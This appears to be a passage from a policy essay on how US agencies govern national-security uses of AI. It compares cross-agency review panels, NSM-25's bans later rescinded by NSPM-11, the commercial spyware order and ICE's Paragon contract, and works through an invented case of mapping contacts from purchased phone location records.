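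Even there, the President's wishes come first. BIS extended the list to cover many listed companies' subsidiaries in September 2025. In November, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, it suspended this change for a year as part of a trade truce.

Deadlines worked when missing them had consequences. The 30-day rule in export licensing prevents Defense, State or Energy from blocking a sale by not responding. The 90-day rule has no comparable effect on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), where applications piled up.

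Handling the cases and records gave an agency almost as much influence as a vote. BIS could remove agreed conditions because it issued the licences, and other departments had to pretend to disagree in order to learn what it knew about a buyer. The NSA holds the same position in the vulnerabilities process. CFIUS avoids part of the problem by getting its threat assessment from an office without a vote.

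Outside parties with a right to be heard improved the procedure, but none of them argues for refusal. Exporters want licences, and foreign buyers want their deals approved. They employ good lawyers, complain to Congress about delays and sometimes sue. In the vulnerabilities process, which also publishes the least, no outside party argues because the manufacturer does not know that its product has a flaw.

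As might be expected of committees that advise the President or work for people he appoints, none of these features did much to restrain the White House. The committees' record supports only the claim that departments can restrain each other when the President has not taken a side, which is narrower than some advocates of joint decisions would like.

### An agency's own use of AI

These bodies rule on sales, purchases, suppliers and disclosures, but none decides whether a military unit may use a language model to rank targets or search phone records.

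Most cross-agency committees begin a review only when there is a transaction, such as when a company applies, a buyer files or an agency considers a supplier. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that openly available AI software already escapes controls on investment because people can use it without any transaction. An analyst can also use an approved model for a new task without a transaction that would start a review. A panel on military use would have to look for cases in the logs, as CFIUS staff look for unfiled deals, or rely on agencies to report themselves.

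The vulnerabilities process is the closest match, because in it an agency asks to keep using something it already has. Its record is not very reassuring. The agency decides what to submit, a secret board hears the case, a contract can block disclosure of the details, and the public gets only a number, years later. A panel modelled on it might occasionally restrain the NSA, but outsiders would be unable to verify that it did.

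Some of the better features would still carry over. A panel could require an agency to renew its permission every year, as the vulnerabilities board does with the flaws it keeps secret. An office without a vote could test the model and write up the facts. The permission could lapse if the agency withheld its logs, which would give the agency a reason not to delay.

It is harder to ensure that someone argues against an intelligence agency's request than against a company's export application, which three departments may object to. If an agency wants to search Americans' location records, the supplier and the agency are likely to be on the same side, and the people in the records will not know about the search. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2015 by telling the foreign intelligence surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances in important cases. A cross-agency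 panel could also appoint such lawyers and give them a right to appeal.

The panel's workload looks manageable. If the Defense Department's 378 known uses of AI led to disputes at the same rate as export licences did in 2023, a panel would hear about six. The number would probably be higher at first, because export officials have had decades to work out which cases are routine. A panel would have the best chance of making a department change its plans on uses that never attract the President's attention, which will be most of the 378.

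## Do fixed rules or case-by-case decisions hold up better?

A cross-agency panel could judge each military use of AI on its facts, or written rules could set out in advance what agencies may not do. The White House has tried versions of both since 2023, each time through a document the President could issue without Congress. That makes the two approaches harder to compare, because when a safeguard disappeared, the cause could be its design or the next President's power to cancel it.

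A safeguard can also fail while it remains in force. It may not cover the use that causes harm, or outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials follow it.

### NSM-25's two lists

The White House issued NSM-25 on 24 October 2024 to carry out part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The White House expected shared, multi-purpose AI to take over work that agencies had done with separate tools, so it made sense to regulate what agencies did with AI instead of naming products. The detail was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It barred agencies from using AI in national security systems "with the intent or purpose" to:

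- profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion
- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
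- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human from steps critical to a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these bans added little. Two prohibited only what was already unlawful, and the one on casualty estimates was a set of conditions rather than a ban. The bans also varied in how easy they were to check. An auditor could pull fifty intelligence reports and look for the warning about AI, but would struggle to prove that an analyst tracked a protester solely because of the protest.

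The other list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with precautions. The framework presumed a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of certain activities, such as classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat, or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. Other entries covered immigration decisions, sensitive nuclear, chemical and biological materials, self-spreading malicious software, and finished intelligence produced by AI alone. A general definition also covered any other use in which AI was a principal basis for a decision that posed significant risks to rights or safety.

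Agencies had to compare every existing and planned use with these definitions. For each high-impact use, they had to describe the purpose, the benefits and the ways the system could fail, and test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it. Agencies also had to train operators and keep monitoring the system. They were not supposed to use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. An agency's chief AI officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI and removing barriers to it, could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time but had to tell the President's national security adviser within three days.

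The framework therefore combined fixed rules with case-by-case decisions, and as written it covered more than some later proposals. For example, it required agencies to assess, as far as practicable, the quality of the data a high-impact system used in operation, a requirement that S. 4656 lacks.

NSM-25 was still in force on the day of the strike on the school in Minab, and agencies should have been following the high-impact practices since April 2025. Support for targeting was not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but Maven could easily have met the general definition. It is not public whether the Defense Department classified Maven as high-impact or assessed its data. Agencies sent their inventories to the national security adviser, and the framework required them to publish only a few things, including their annual number of waivers and any categories they added to the lists.

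President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through NSPM-11. Agencies lost their common list of bans and the duty to assess high-impact uses. Laws and Directive 3000.09 still applied, and agencies may have kept internal policies written under the framework until they revised them. But the White House cancelled the old policy before writing its replacement, which was due on 3 September and does not appear to be public. One of the bodies responsible for the replacement is the Committee on National Security Systems. According to the White House, it includes the defense secretary and the intelligence director through their chief information officers. Those officers know a great deal about securing networks, but that expertise differs from what is needed to decide when software may call someone a terrorist.

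Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, is less troubled by the change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Nguyen give separate assessments, he sees "more continuity than change" in policy because both memoranda keep humans accountable. He is right about accountability, but analysts could use the old framework to find out whether a report needed a warning about AI, and NSPM-11 does not include that guidance.

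The same President dropped such requirements for intelligence agencies but kept a form of them for civilian agencies, including benefits offices. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises the April 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which still require risk management for high-impact AI.

### The spyware order and ICE's contract

Commercial spyware lets a customer break into a phone remotely and read its messages. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, whose title begins with the word "Prohibition". Yet the text of the White House's *Prohibition on Use by the United States Government of Commercial Spyware* (2023) names no forbidden product. It asks officials to make a judgment in each case:

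1. Before buying, the agency reviews a classified assessment of spyware that the Director of National Intelligence updates twice a year.
2. The agency decides whether the product poses significant security risks to the government, or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. Evidence that a foreign government used the vendor's products against journalists or activists counts against it. Steps such as cancelling the offending customer's contract count in its favour.
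3. One of six officials certifies that the risks are not significant. They are the defense secretary, the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security, and the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the NSA. Only the attorney general may delegate this, and only to the deputy.
4. The head of the agency notifies the national security adviser and waits seven days, unless the adviser clears the use sooner.

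An official on the same list can waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, and must notify the President within 72 hours. The number of purchases the order has prevented is unknown because the agencies send their reports to the White House.

On 27 September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, signed a $2 million contract with the American arm of Paragon Solutions, the Israeli-founded maker of the spyware tool Graphite. The government suspended the contract on 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. Access Now, a digital rights group, notes that this was a week after news of the contract broke. So the order had an effect, but officials stopped the deal after they had signed it and the press had reported it.

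Early in 2025, WhatsApp found that someone had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists, with Paragon's Graphite spyware. ICE reactivated its contract with Paragon that August, after an American private equity firm had bought the company. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the sale let ICE get around a ban on foreign-controlled spyware.

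The sale helped ICE less than it might seem, because the order's clause on foreign control applies only when the controlling party spies on the United States, and a vendor's record of misuse counts regardless of who owns it. However, Paragon said it had dropped its Italian intelligence customers after a dispute over the hacking of a journalist, and the order allows officials to count that in its favor. A reasonable official might have approved or refused Graphite, and the public has not seen the reasoning behind the decision.

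NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reported that ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. But on 1 April the acting head of ICE told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved a commercial tool, which he did not name, for use against fentanyl traffickers who communicate through encrypted platforms (ICE, 2026). Access Now believes the tool is Paragon's, and the department told NPR it would not confirm or deny what it uses.

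ICE's acting head also wrote that he had certified the tool under the order himself. His office is not one of the six that may do so, and the secretary of homeland security may not delegate the task. The secretary may also have signed a certificate, but the letter does not mention one. If the secretary did not sign one, ICE broke the order's simplest requirement and disclosed the violation in the same letter to Congress that claimed compliance.

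Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, asked for the compliance records on 23 July. In his letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), he complains that the committee's staff had been waiting for a substantive answer since December. The news site 404 Media went to court, and its article *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE redacted essentially everything.

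ICE and Peters both still treated the order as binding in 2026, after the President who signed it had left office. But the policy around it has weakened. The Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator, another spyware product, according to Michigan Public (2026). The order's test is also flexible enough that officials can apply it more leniently without amending it.

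### The computing-power threshold

Biden's 2023 AI order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations. A fixed number like this is easy to check because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has paid for, and nobody has to judge whether a risk is "significant".

The threshold's weakness was that it measured computing power. Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it missed military users. It could also miss powerful models, because researchers had already built equally capable copies of large models with less computing. The threshold lasted about 15 months, until Trump revoked the executive order that set it in January 2025.

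*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the administration first told officials to end its predecessor's measures on advanced models, then took a more cautious line in June 2026. When the government returned to supervising new models, it chose to test their hacking ability rather than restore those measures. Hacking ability is a better guide to danger, but the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check the new threshold.

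### Rule or process, statute or order

One sentence of NSPM-11 ended both the bans and the case-by-case assessments in NSM-25, so NSM-25 does not show that bans are less durable. Both were presidential policy, and the next President disagreed with it. If Congress had passed the same text as a law, both would have stayed in force until Congress repealed them.

The computing threshold was a poor measure, and setting it by statute would have made it harder to correct. A technical figure that may be wrong within two years belongs in a document that officials can change quickly, provided the statute says what the figure is for and requires officials to publish it.

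The trouble at ICE came mostly from a process in which a vague test gave officials room to reach the answer they wanted, and the agency that wanted the spyware held the evidence. Putting the order into law would help a little. Congress could require a copy of each certificate, so that Peters would not have to ask for one, and could make any uncertified purchase void. But the secretary of homeland security could still sign a weak certificate, and a committee would then have to dispute the secretary's judgment about classified facts.

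Some of this is already in statute. A section of the U.S. Code on foreign commercial spyware is separate from the order, and the order's intelligence assessment must include work that Congress requires. If a President revoked the order, that statutory work would continue, but the six officials' duty to certify would end. In *Knight Institute Urges Congress to Limit ICE's Access to Spyware Technologies*, the Knight First Amendment Institute asks Congress to limit when agencies may use spyware at all, because parts of the executive branch may not be following its own vetting rules.

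A process that Congress has written into law can still fail, as the backlog of export licences shows. None of the NSM-25 framework, the spyware order or S. 4656 gives anyone a right to enforce it in court. A statute is harder to cancel than an order, but someone still needs standing and evidence to enforce it.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues in a piece to which Horowitz also contributed that Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance, because NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what "lawful" means. Horowitz cautions that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. That risk is a reason to write statutes whose violations are easy to prove.

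### An invented case: mapping contacts from phone records

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department has bought location records for two million phones in and around a foreign port. About 20,000 of them, or 1 percent, are in the United States most nights. The agency wants to use a commercial model on its classified network to map a smuggling ring's contacts by finding phones that are repeatedly in the same place at the same time. Some of the people linked this way will be strangers who take the same bus. The analysts already have access to the model, so the task needs no new contract.

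| Who oversees | Who learns of it | Who can stop it | The test | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | The agency's managers and lawyers | The agency head, the defense secretary or the President | Is it lawful? | A legal opinion, and whatever logs the agency keeps |
| Supplier | Perhaps nobody at the company, unless it has cleared staff in place | The company, if it finds out and its contract forbids the use | Does it break the contract's surveillance term? | The contract, and logs the company may be unable to read |
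| Congress, through S. 4656 | A senior official, and the Armed Services Committees if officials notify them | The department, or Congress by changing the law or the funding | Does it map the contacts of a "United States person" in the country? | Written approval, logs and any notice, probably classified |
| Joint panel | Every member, if the agency applies | The panel, unless the President overrules it | Do the benefits justify the risks, and on what conditions? | Written reasons and an expiry date |
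| Independent body | Its reviewers, possibly months later | Under most American proposals nobody outside the agency, though a Dutch-style board could | Did the agency obey the law, and does the method work? | A classified report, and perhaps a public summary |

Under the chain of command, the request probably goes through. NSPM-11 forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and the agency's own lawyers would decide whether bought records fall under that. A supplier that bans mass surveillance of Americans could make a decent argument against the request, but only if it can see the prompts. The agency could reply that its target is a foreign port and that data on the 20,000 phones happened to be in the file.

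S. 4656 gives the clearest answer. It would forbid the agency from using AI to map the contacts of citizens and permanent residents who are in the country, unless an exception applied, such as a specific threat to the military. Location records do not show citizenship, so the safe course would be to remove all 20,000 phones first. But the smugglers' American partner may be the most valuable person in the file, and the agency would have to look for that person some other way. The bill would not apply if the CIA made the same request.

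As a compromise, a panel might let the agency search the foreign phones, hide the American ones until a judge approved a closer look, and require the agency to delete the rest within 90 days. This is probably the best of the five outcomes for both the investigation and the people in the records. But it depends on the agency applying to the panel and describing the file honestly.

An independent body would step in later but might read existing law more strictly than the agency did. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, for example, found ICE's purchases of real location data illegal, and the programme shut down in 2023, according to the Office of Congressman John Garamendi. Garamendi and dozens of other House Democrats have since asked for a new investigation because ICE and other agencies in the department had started buying the data again.

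Suppose that a month later an analyst asks the model to rank everyone on the map by how suspicious they look. S. 4656 would still protect the same Americans, because it names risk scores as well as contact maps, but it would not protect a dock worker in the foreign port. NSM-25's framework would have presumed that labelling him a security threat was high-impact if the label could affect his safety or liberty, and would have required an assessment. A panel's permission would cover the ranking only if its members had worded it loosely. A careful panel would have approved only contact mapping. Under each of these approaches, someone would have to read the logs to learn that the analyst had made the request.

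### A short list of bans, with review for the rest

Fixed bans work best for acts that officials can describe in advance, seldom have a good reason to commit and cannot easily hide. Letting a model launch a nuclear weapon fits that description. So does building a contact map of people in the United States without a judge's approval, if the ban covers every intelligence agency and does not depend on proving anyone's "purpose". Using a model to support targeting does not fit, because commanders have legitimate reasons to do it and the danger depends on how well the model works and how fast people approve its results.

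Congress could put a few such bans in statute and send the remaining high-risk uses to a joint review. The statute should also set the review procedure, including who must sign, when permission expires and which committees receive the decision, because a department in a hurry will want to skip those steps. Technical tests and thresholds could stay in guidance. NSM-25 let department heads add to its lists, and a statute could do the same while allowing only Congress to remove items.

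The weak point of combining fixed bans with case-by-case review is deciding which one applies. An agency facing a ban will describe its project as one that only needs review, just as the agency in the invented case would call its file foreign. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could check that description against a sample of what analysts typed.

Even a short list would be hard to get through Congress. The Senate committee accepted a narrow ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on warrantless contact maps would face more resistance, because agencies can already buy the records and presumably find them useful.
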